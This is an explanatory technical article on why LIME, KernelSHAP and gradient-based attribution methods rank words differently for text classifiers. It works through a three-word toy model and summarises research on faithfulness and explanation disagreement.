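# Why LIME, KernelSHAP and gradient-based methods disagree about which words matter to a text classifier

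## What is a word-importance score, and when do two of them disagree?

A word-importance score is a number that rates how much a word in a text mattered to a classifier's output. These scores are part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. Six methods for computing them are commonly compared: LIME, KernelSHAP, Gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They often rank the words differently for the same classifier and text, so a user who runs two of them may get two different explanations of the same prediction.

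### From text to verdict

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or toxic and harmless comments. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) used a classifier that splits "unloading" into "un" and "##loading" (the hash marks show that the piece continues a word). For each token, the classifier looks up an embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the token inside the model.

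An encoder then combines the embeddings, because a word's contribution depends on the words around it, so "moving" contributes something different after "not". An LSTM, the usual kind of recurrent network, processes the tokens in order and updates a running summary at each step. A transformer, such as BERT or the smaller DistilBERT, recomputes each token's vector in every layer from a weighted sum over all the tokens. By the end, no part of the computation belongs to one word alone, so nobody can read a word's importance directly from the network.

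The last layer turns the mixture into a logit, a score for a class that can take any value. With two classes a single logit *f* is enough, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half. The curve relating logit to probability flattens at both ends, so raising the logit from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. A word can therefore change the logit a lot but the probability very little, so it matters which of the two a method explains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, explain the probability, while Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, define these methods on the logit.

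### What an attribution adds

A text classifier outputs a label and a confidence score, but not how much each word contributed to them. An attribution adds a list of importance scores, one per word or token, for that one prediction. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as a vector of such scores, which can be sorted into a ranking. Many methods give signed scores, positive if the word pushed the output towards the class in question and negative if it pushed against it. The scores are local, meaning that they describe a single prediction and not the classifier as a whole, so a word may rank first for one review and near the bottom for the next.

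Every such score also depends on a comparison, which is seldom shown with the score. Saying that "superb" raised the output means that the output would have been lower otherwise, and making that comparison requires another input to run through the model. This input, called the baseline, stands for "no information". It could be an empty text. Neely and colleagues used the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists other options for text: an embedding of all zeros, the average embedding, or the special tokens for unknown and masked words. Nobody would write any of these as a text, and there is no obvious reason why a classifier should treat them all as equally empty.

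The six methods fall into two families. Surrogate methods, here LIME and KernelSHAP, delete or mask words in many combinations and record the classifier's output each time. They then fit a linear model to the results and use its weights as the scores.

The gradient methods discussed here are Gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They use the derivative of the output with respect to the token embeddings, which measures how fast the output changes as an embedding moves slightly. They need access to the model's internals, whereas a surrogate method needs only its outputs.

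### A model with three words

A toy model is enough to set the methods against each other. Take a review that contains the words "superb", "moving" and "film". Give each word a number that is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent: $x_1$ for "superb", $x_2$ for "moving", $x_3$ for "film". The model's score for "positive" is

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$$

With all three words present, *f* is 1.1. Removing either "superb" or "moving" leaves it at 1.1, but removing both lowers it to 0.1. An empty review scores 0. The product term makes the two praise words redundant, so either one alone produces nearly all of the score and the other adds nothing. This redundancy is common in real reviews, since people who like a film tend to say so more than once.

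"Superb" could be called unimportant, because removing it leaves the score unchanged, or very important, because it can produce the verdict on its own. Both answers are true of the formula. "Superb" and "moving" enter it in the same way, so any method that treats words symmetrically must give them equal scores. But some of the six methods rank "film" first, above both words of praise, and others rank it last. The calculations for each method come later.

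In this example, the numbers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have two roles. They record which words are present, as a surrogate method requires, and they stand in for the embeddings, so that a gradient method has something to differentiate. A word is either present in a review or absent, but the formula also gives a value at in-between points such as $x_1 = 0.5$, and some gradient methods use such points.

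The methods disagree even though nothing in the toy model is hidden and a reader can check every output by hand. Better access to the model would not help, because the disagreement comes from the form of the answer. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) describes additivity, the treatment of each word's contribution as independent and quantifiable, as a common simplifying assumption of these methods. The toy model violates this assumption because "superb" and "moving" share a term. Its formula has four terms but the attribution has only three scores, so each method needs a rule for handling the shared term.

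### What counts as disagreement

Two attributions of the same prediction nearly always contain different numbers, and this by itself means little. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 24 of them said that raw values from different methods are not comparable. LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP returns Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. The interviewees did expect different methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a clear disagreement between two explanations of the same refused loan, in which "bankruptcy" counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

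With text, people usually look at the highest-scoring words, and these can vary a great deal between methods. Kamp and colleagues compared the top four tokens under six methods (similar but not identical to the six here) for a pair of short sentences totalling 13 tokens. No two methods gave the same four, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one top four. For most methods, however, the top four included at least one word from each of the same two verb phrases, "are standing" and "are unloading". Whether this counts as disagreement depends on whether one compares tokens or phrases.

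### Faithful and plausible

When two lists conflict, most people will prefer the one that makes sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain why this is risky in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a tidy explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looks like nonsense, because the judge would be more likely to doubt the nonsense.

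An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

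Nearly everyone would want "film" ranked last in the three-word review, because they know how people write about films. They would want this just as strongly if an accident of the training data had made the classifier rely on "film". In that case, the useful list would be the faithful one, which ranks "film" high even though that looks silly.

Faithfulness is much harder to establish than plausibility, which researchers can test by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short of the full model loses something, that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", and that researchers should look for explanations faithful enough for a given use. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions. Neely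 and colleagues point out that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many rankings could be equally faithful, as seems to be the case for the toy model.

### How the problem got its name

The debate began with attention, a component of many language classifiers that computes a weight for each token. Researchers had been presenting these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that in recurrent classifiers the weights correlated only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving a word out. They could also substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was" while the output stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the*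 explanation, and that its value as an explanation depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position, finding attention to be a noisy guide to importance. Although Jain and Wallace had warned that gradient scores were not "ground truth" either, researchers came to judge new explanations by their correlation with established ones. In 2021 Neely and colleagues found that the established methods mostly failed to agree with one another, and urged researchers to stop using this test. A year later Krishna and colleagues extended the study of such disagreement to tables and images, and called it the "disagreement problem". The problem persists with newer models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compared LIME with a form of Integrated Gradients on a language-model task and found that the two shared a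 top-ranked explanation only about one time in five.

### What depends on the answer

People often use these methods to check whether a classifier is doing well for bad reasons. In the standard success story, from the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are scraps of message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Such a word is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and the accuracy figure did not reveal it.

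The story would have been less happy with a second method that ranked "Posting" near the bottom. Bastings and colleagues show what that looks like, with a BERT classifier and a film review that contains the name "eastwood". A version of Gradient gives the name the highest score of any token, Gradient × Input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients places it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to reward certain names can find support for the suspicion here, or evidence against it, depending on which method happens to be installed. (LIME sides with a gradient method in this case, so the split does not always run between the two families.)

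Checks for bias have the same problem. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied hate-speech detectors that may react to the mention of a group rather than to hostility towards it. They replaced the words for one race, gender or religion with those for another and measured how much the output changed. Then they tested whether attributions would have flagged the predictions that changed most, by giving the identity words high scores. The best of the 16 variants did this well. But gradient methods did considerably worse when the researchers averaged the numbers in each token's vector than when they took its length, although both versions start from the same gradients. None of the variants was reliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

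The people who have to act on a score often didn't choose the method that produced it. Neely and colleagues describe a moderator handling an appeal against the automatic removal of a post for misinformation. With the suspect words marked, the moderator can go straight to the passage that supposedly triggered the removal, but can't tell whether another method would have marked a different passage.

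## How do LIME and KernelSHAP score a word?

LIME and KernelSHAP, the two surrogate methods, both score words by fitting a linear formula to a classifier's outputs on shortened texts. Their scores still often differ noticeably because the two methods give the shortened texts very different weights in the fit.

### LIME, step by step

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure as LIME's software implements it. For a text with *d* distinct words, LIME picks a number from 1 to *d*, each equally likely, and then chooses that many distinct words at random. It deletes every occurrence of the chosen words, runs the classifier on the remaining text, and records the probability of the class being explained. By default, it collects 5,000 samples.

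For each sample LIME keeps a mask, a string of *d* zeros and ones with a 1 for every word that is still there. The mask of the original text is all ones. LIME measures how far a sample is from the original by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two masks. If *s* of the *d* words remain, that cosine is $\sqrt{s/d}$, whichever words they are. The sample's weight in the fit is

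$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls as words disappear, and its default is 0.25. (The documentation of the LIME package gives 25, because the code multiplies the distance by 100.)

The final step is a ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large coefficients. If $y_i$ is the classifier's output on sample *i*, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 when that sample contains word *j*, LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

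$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

The score of word *j* is $\beta_j$. The default penalty, $\lambda = 1$, has little effect with thousands of samples and a few dozen words, so Mardaoui and Garreau set $\lambda$ to zero in their analysis.

Users normally see only part of the result. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words in an explanation because, they argued, nobody can take in hundreds of weights. LIME's software sets the cap at ten by default. It also ignores word order by default, so two occurrences of "not" share a single score even if they affect the sentence's meaning differently. For classifiers that use word order, such as LSTMs and transformers, LIME has a setting that scores each position separately and replaces removed words with a placeholder.

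### What LIME's scores settle down to

Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same text give slightly different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge, as the number of samples grows, to a fixed vector that depends only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. The theorem is a weak guarantee in practice, because the number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of *d* and with a factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth. In their experiments, though, the scores from 100 runs with the usual 5,000 samples each clustered around the predicted values.

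They also derived a formula for the limit. When the bandwidth is very wide and the text is long, a word's score is roughly proportional to the classifier's average output on samples that contain the word, minus the typical average on samples that contain some other word.

The limit is also linear in the model. If a classifier's output is the sum of the outputs of two simpler models, LIME's scores for the classifier are the sums of its scores for the two models. So we can work out LIME's scores for simple models and add them up. The simplest is a model that outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. LIME gives that word a score of exactly 1 and every other word a score of 0.

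Mardaoui and Garreau then tried a rule that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave "food" the highest score, "about" and "everything" high scores, and the rest scores near zero.

Their other test case is a linear model on TF-IDF values. TF-IDF is an older way of turning a text into numbers, which gives a word a high value if it is frequent in the text and rare in the collection. The model multiplies each word's value by a coefficient and adds up the products. One might expect LIME to return these products, but it returns about 1.36 times as much:

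$$\beta_j \approx 1.36 \times \text{coefficient}_j \times \text{TF-IDF value}_j$$

The extra 36% arises because the software rescales each TF-IDF vector to length one, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. In a typical sample, a remaining word therefore has a higher value than it did in the full text, which raises its score. The factor is the same for every word, so the ranking is right. Mardaoui and Garreau derived this result by assuming an infinitely wide bandwidth, but it matched runs at the default setting on a text with 29 distinct words.

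These results are reassuring, but they apply to models that can be understood without LIME. They also don't establish whether the default bandwidth is a good choice. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they show a word whose score changes sign when the bandwidth changes.

### Shapley values

KernelSHAP starts from the game theory question of how to divide joint earnings among players according to what each contributed. A player's contribution may depend on who has already joined, so in 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the players one at a time, recording how much the total rises when each one joins, and averaging each player's increases over all possible orders.

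In a text classifier, the players are words and the earnings are the output. The three words of the review from the previous section can be added in six orders. "Superb" raises the score by 1 if it is added before "moving", and by 0 if it is added after, because "moving" has already raised the score by that point. "Superb" comes before "moving" in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5, and the same reasoning gives "moving" 0.5. "Film" adds 0.1 in every order, so its value is 0.1.

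Many orders put the same words ahead of a given word, so the average can be written as a sum over sets of words. Write *N* for all *d* words and $v(S)$ for the classifier's output when only the words in *S* are present. The Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the rise in output when word *i* is added to the words in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before it. In each order, the rises add up to the output on the full text minus the output on the baseline, so their averages over all orders do too. In the example, 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is the full review's score of 1.1 minus the empty review's score of 0.

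Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that any method that explains an output as a constant plus one score per feature, as LIME does, should use Shapley values as the scores. Their reason is that only Shapley values have three properties together. Under local accuracy, the constant and the scores must add up to the model's output. Under missingness, a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Under consistency, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's score must not fall.

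The theorem holds for a given definition of $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the known words, which is awkward to compute for text. For "superb" and "film", one would have to average the classifier's output over all the reviews that might contain those two words, weighted by how likely each review is. In practice, users replace the missing words with a fixed baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Two users who choose different baselines are using different definitions of $v(S)$, so their scores can differ even though each set is the unique correct one for its definition.

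Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match how people assign credit. In one experiment, 52 people read about three men who win money according to the best quiz score among them. The men answer five, four and no questions correctly, so together they win five dollars. Their Shapley values are three dollars, two dollars and nothing. In this experiment and a similar one about symptoms of an illness, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the scores of LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a neural network. These results are evidence that Shapley values are plausible, in the sense of the previous section, but they have less bearing on faithfulness because the participants were dividing credit in stories they fully understood.

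### From Shapley values to KernelSHAP

A text of 44 different words has about 17.6 trillion possible subsets, so nobody can compute its Shapley values by running the classifier on each one. Lundberg and Lee found that a regression like LIME's gives the same values if it uses the right weights, and that a sample of the subsets is then enough for an estimate. KernelSHAP is this regression. It drops the penalty term and gives each text that keeps *s* of the *d* words the weight

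$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

where $\binom{d}{s}$ is the number of different texts that keep *s* words. For the full text and the empty text the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. An infinite weight means that the fitted formula has to match the classifier exactly on those two texts. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) accordingly writes the method as a least-squares problem over all the other texts, with two conditions attached: the constant equals the output on the empty text, and the constant plus all the scores equals the output on the full one. This is how KernelSHAP guarantees that its scores sum to the change from the baseline. LIME has no such condition.

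Software can't use infinite weights, so Captum, a library of attribution methods, gives the full and the empty text a weight of 1,000,000 each and every other sample a weight of 1. It applies the rest of the kernel when it samples. It first chooses how many words to keep, drawing sizes with a larger total weight more often, and then picks that many words at random. By default, the SHAP library runs the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features, or 2,136 times for 44 words. Since version 0.47, it also keeps only the ten strongest features unless the user asks for more. The scores must still sum to the full change in output, so in a long text those ten words also get credit for whatever the other words contributed.

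### The same deletions with different weights

Both methods use least squares to fit a linear formula to the classifier's outputs on shortened texts. For this reason, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) groups them in a framework that also includes the gradient methods. The two methods differ in how much weight they give each shortened text in the fit.

Comparing the two methods' weights requires accounting for the number of texts of each size. With 44 different words, 44 texts keep a single word and about 2.1 trillion keep 22. LIME samples every size equally often, so $\pi$ also gives the relative influence of each size as a whole. KernelSHAP's weight has the number of texts of each size, $\binom{d}{s}$, in its denominator, so multiplying the weight by that number leaves $(d-1)/(s(d-s))$ for the whole size. The table shows both totals for a 44-word text.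 The scale of each column is arbitrary, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Words kept out of 44 | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 33 | 0.866 | 0.118 |
| 22 | 0.503 | 0.089 |
| 11 | 0.135 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 1.000 |

LIME gives a text steadily less weight as more words are removed, so a text with one word left gets about a three-hundredth of the weight of a text with one word missing. KernelSHAP gives these two texts the same weight and gives the least to texts with half their words left. Texts with at most 11 words left receive under 3% of LIME's total weight but 38% of KernelSHAP's. The 38% excludes the empty text, which the formula has to match exactly.

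Each pattern follows from the method's aim. LIME aims to describe how the classifier behaves near the original text, so it gives little weight to a version of a review with only one word left. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added. The word is as likely to be added first as last, so its effect on an empty text counts as much as its effect on a nearly complete one. The drawback is that KernelSHAP relies heavily on the classifier's outputs for fragments of one or two words, which few classifiers have seen in training.

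Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, compared their method with LIME on two decision trees. The sizes of the scores changed noticeably on a tree that used 3 of 100 features, and some effects reversed direction on a tree that used all 10 of its features. Lundberg and Lee attributed this to the choice of weights, but the weights were probably not the only difference between the methods, because the inputs were tables of features and LIME's software also generates its samples differently for tables.

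The weights also depend on which implementation of LIME is used. Captum's *Lime* keeps each word with probability 0.5, independently of the others. For a 44-word text, this nearly always leaves between 12 and 32 words, so the nearly complete texts that dominate the original method hardly ever occur. Captum also uses 25 samples instead of 5,000, a bandwidth of 1.0 instead of 0.25, and a different form of regression. Reporting "LIME scores" without naming the package leaves all of these settings unspecified.

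### The three-word review under both methods

The toy model from the previous section, $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$, is small enough that we can trace how the weights affect the scores. These are its outputs on every text the methods can produce, with each text's weight in the fit.

| Words kept | Output | LIME weight | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, moving, film | 1.1 | 1 (sampled once) | exact match |
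| superb, moving | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| superb, film | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| moving, film | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| superb | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| moving | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| none | 0 | 0.0003 | exact match |

In the two-word texts, "superb" and "moving" together score 1.0, and replacing either one with "film" raises the score to 1.1. In the one-word texts, a word of praise scores 1.0 and "film" scores 0.1. The advantage of a praise word over "film" is therefore −0.1 in the two-word texts and 0.9 in the one-word texts, and the gap between the two words' fitted scores is a weighted average of these numbers. KernelSHAP weights both sizes equally, so its gap is 0.4. LIME gives the two-word texts about three times the weight of the one-word texts, so its gap is 0.14. If LIME's bandwidth were narrow enough to give the one-word texts almost no weight, "film" would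 get the highest score.

KernelSHAP's scores must also add up to 1.1. With a gap of 0.4, the only solution is the Shapley values, which are 0.5 for each praise word and 0.1 for "film". With many samples and no penalty, LIME gives each praise word 0.41 and "film" 0.28. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but a praise word scores five times as much as "film" under KernelSHAP and only about one and a half times as much under LIME.

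LIME's fitted constant is 0.33. Adding the three scores gives a prediction of 1.43 for the full review, but the model's output is 1.1. Local accuracy fails here because the unaltered review is only one of 5,000 samples, so it has little influence on the fit. Users can detect the poor fit from two numbers the LIME software returns, the formula's prediction for the original text and R², which is the share of the variation in the samples' outputs that the formula accounts for. Here R² would be about 0.42.

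The score for "film" also breaks consistency. "Film" adds exactly 0.1 to any set of words, whether or not the model includes the product term $x_1x_2$. Without that term the model is linear, and LIME gives "film" a score of 0.1. With the term, the score rises to 0.28 because LIME assigns "film" part of the combined effect of the two praise words.

This spill-over occurs mostly because the text is short. If we add 41 words that have no effect on the output, making a 44-word review, LIME's scores become about 0.36 for each praise word and 0.10 for "film", while KernelSHAP's stay at 0.5 and 0.1. The methods now agree on "film" but differ more on the praise words. LIME's heaviest samples keep most of the review, so when "superb" is missing, "moving" is usually still there and the review still gets the point. Under KernelSHAP's weights, "moving" is there only half of the time. So in reviews of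 ordinary length, LIME gives less credit than KernelSHAP to words that repeat each other's message.

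## How do gradient methods score a word?

The four gradient methods score a word from the derivative of the output with respect to the word's embedding. They differ in where they measure this derivative and in whether they multiply it by the embedding. On the three-word review, three of the four methods rank "film" first.

### What there is to differentiate

A derivative requires an input that can change by a tiny amount. A pixel can get 1% brighter, but nobody can change "superb" by 1%, so a text has no derivative with respect to a word. It does have one with respect to the embeddings, because everything the classifier does with them is arithmetic on continuous numbers. As Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) point out in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, the phrase "gradient with respect to a token" is a slight abuse of language, because it refers to the gradient with respect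 to the embedding. If the embedding $e_t$ of token *t* has *D* numbers, so does the gradient:

$$g_t = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,D}}\right)$$

Computing the gradients for every token takes one forward run of the classifier and one backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients during training. LIME runs the classifier 5,000 times by default.

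*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), an early application to text, justifies using the gradient by treating it as the slope of a linear approximation. If the embedding moves by a small $\delta$, the output changes by about $g_t \cdot \delta$, the sum of the products of matching numbers in $g_t$ and $\delta$. For larger moves, the approximation can be badly wrong.

### Gradient and Gradient × Input

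The Gradient method usually takes the length of the gradient vector as the token's score, and Gradient × Input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$\text{Gradient: } \lVert g_t \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{D} g_{t,j}^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Gradient × Input: } g_t \cdot e_t = \sum_{j=1}^{D} g_{t,j}\, e_{t,j}$$

Both need one forward run and one backward pass.

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to turn a sensitivity into a contribution. In a linear model with a term $w x$, the gradient is $w$ whatever the value of $x$, but the term adds $w x$ to the output. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the difference on a small network trained on 2,000 made-up examples. The target added together three features, the square of a fourth and some noise. Gradient scored the first three features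 close to 1 whatever their values, while the Gradient × Input scores varied with the values. Koenen and Wright argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and less because some explanations are better than others.

For text, a token's Gradient × Input score also estimates, without running the classifier again, how much the output would fall if the token's embedding $e_t$ were set to zero. Setting it to zero changes the embedding by $-e_t$, so the linear approximation predicts that the output will fall by $g_t \cdot e_t$.

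The dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding is the nearest thing to a derivative with respect to the word itself. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the table of all embeddings by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) notes that the dot product equals the derivative with respect to that 1. It therefore measures how fast the output changes as the "amount" of the word drops slightly below one.

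### One score from several hundred numbers

The gradient has one number for each dimension of the word's embedding, and single dimensions have no interpretable meaning (*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, 2020). Gradient methods therefore reduce the vector to one score. Besides the L2 norm (the vector's length) and the dot product, people use the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) and the mean. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) lists the mean and the L2 norm as the usual choices in earlier work.

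The choice can move a word from one end of the ranking to the other. Here are three tokens with two-number embeddings:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (0.6, 0.6) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Embedding | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| L2 norm | 2.24 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| L1 norm | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| Dot product | 0 | 1.2 | −1.0 |

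Token A has by far the largest norm, but its dot product is $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 2 = 0$, so it ranks last by absolute dot product. The norm measures how fast the output changes in the steepest of all the directions in which the embedding could move, and hardly any of those directions lead to another word. The dot product measures the change only as the embedding moves towards or away from zero. For token A the two directions are at right angles, so shrinking the embedding slightly has almost no effect on the output, while moving it slightly along the gradient changes the output quickly. This kind of conflict could produce the "eastwood" case from the first section, where the name was at the top by norm and at the bottom by dot product.

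Norms are never negative, so they can't show whether a word pushed towards the predicted class or against it. In a sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and Gradient × Input showed that it counted against a positive verdict.

The mean has a sign, but the sign is hard to interpret. Averaging the gradient gives the rate of change when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, and there is no reason for that direction to be meaningful. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT classifiers to rely on planted tokens and checked how many of those tokens each method ranked at the top. Gradient with either norm ranked between 87% and 100% of them there, depending on the dataset and the kind of shortcut, compared with 34% to 46% for Gradient with the mean and 29% to 59% for Gradient × Input. On an LSTM, however,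 Gradient × Input beat the L2 norm on seven of nine test sets, so a reduction that works for one architecture can't be assumed to work for another.

Lopardo and colleagues worked out the gradient exactly for a classifier with a single layer of attention, which makes it possible to see what each reduction picks up. With one attention head it is

$$g_t = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top w + \frac{w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\; W_k^\top q \right]$$

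Here $\alpha_t$ is the token's attention weight, $v_t = W_v e_t$ is the vector that the token passes on, $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of those vectors, and $w$ contains the last layer's weights. The vector $q$ and the matrix $W_k$ determine the attention weights, and $d_{\text{att}}$ is a fixed scaling constant. The first term in the bracket comes from the change in $v_t$, and the second from the change in $\alpha_t$.

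If the second term is small because attention depends only weakly on the embeddings, the rest of the bracket is the same vector for every token, so the norm ranks tokens purely by attention weight. If the weights are also equal, the norm gives every word the same score. The dot product becomes $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$, which is the token's signed contribution to the output. The dot product is clearly the better choice for a model this simple, but the BERT results show that it isn't necessarily better for a deep network.

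### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced *SmoothGrad* for image classifiers, where maps of the raw gradient look speckled. They suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To check, they moved from one image to another that no person could tell apart from it, and followed the derivative for a single pixel. It swung widely, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients:

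$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{e_t} f(e + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a separate sample of Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, added to all the embeddings *e* of the text. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with $\sigma$ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad takes 50 times as much computation as Gradient. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of input dimensions. This is useful for text, because even a 44-word review can easily have over ten thousand input dimensions.

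Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they based their case for SmoothGrad on whether its maps highlighted the object and left the background alone. They acknowledged that a speckled map might still be faithful. It's not obvious how this visual test applies to text. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but a high score on "superb" next to a low score on "a" isn't a sign of noise.

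For text, the user also has to average gradients over noisy copies and reduce each word's gradient vector to a single number, and the order of these steps can change the score. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language models, averages the gradient vectors, as in the formula above. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) takes the norm of each noisy gradient first and then averages the norms. If two noisy copies of a text give the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average vector has norm 0, while the average of the norms is 1. Averaging the norms therefore does not cancel the fluctuations that SmoothGrad was designed to remove.

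### Why "film" comes first

In the three-word review, each embedding is a single number equal to 1, and the output is $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 - x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 1 - x_1, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_3} = 0.1$$

With all the words present, Gradient gives "superb" 0, "moving" 0 and "film" 0.1. Gradient × Input gives the same scores because each embedding is 1. SmoothGrad replaces $1 - x_2$ with $1 - (1 + \varepsilon)$, which averages to zero at any noise level, so its scores also converge to 0, 0 and 0.1. All three methods rank "film", which is nearly irrelevant, above both words of praise.

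By contrast, the variant that averages norms gives each praise word the average size of the noise, about $0.8\,\sigma$. At a noise level of 0.10 that is 0.08 and "film" still comes first, but at 0.15 it is 0.12 and "film" comes last. Both noise levels are within the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

The zeros come from saturation, which means that the output has levelled off with respect to a feature that helped to raise it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x* is the only reason the output is 1. In the review, "moving" is already enough to add the point for praise, so a little more or less of "superb" doesn't change the score.

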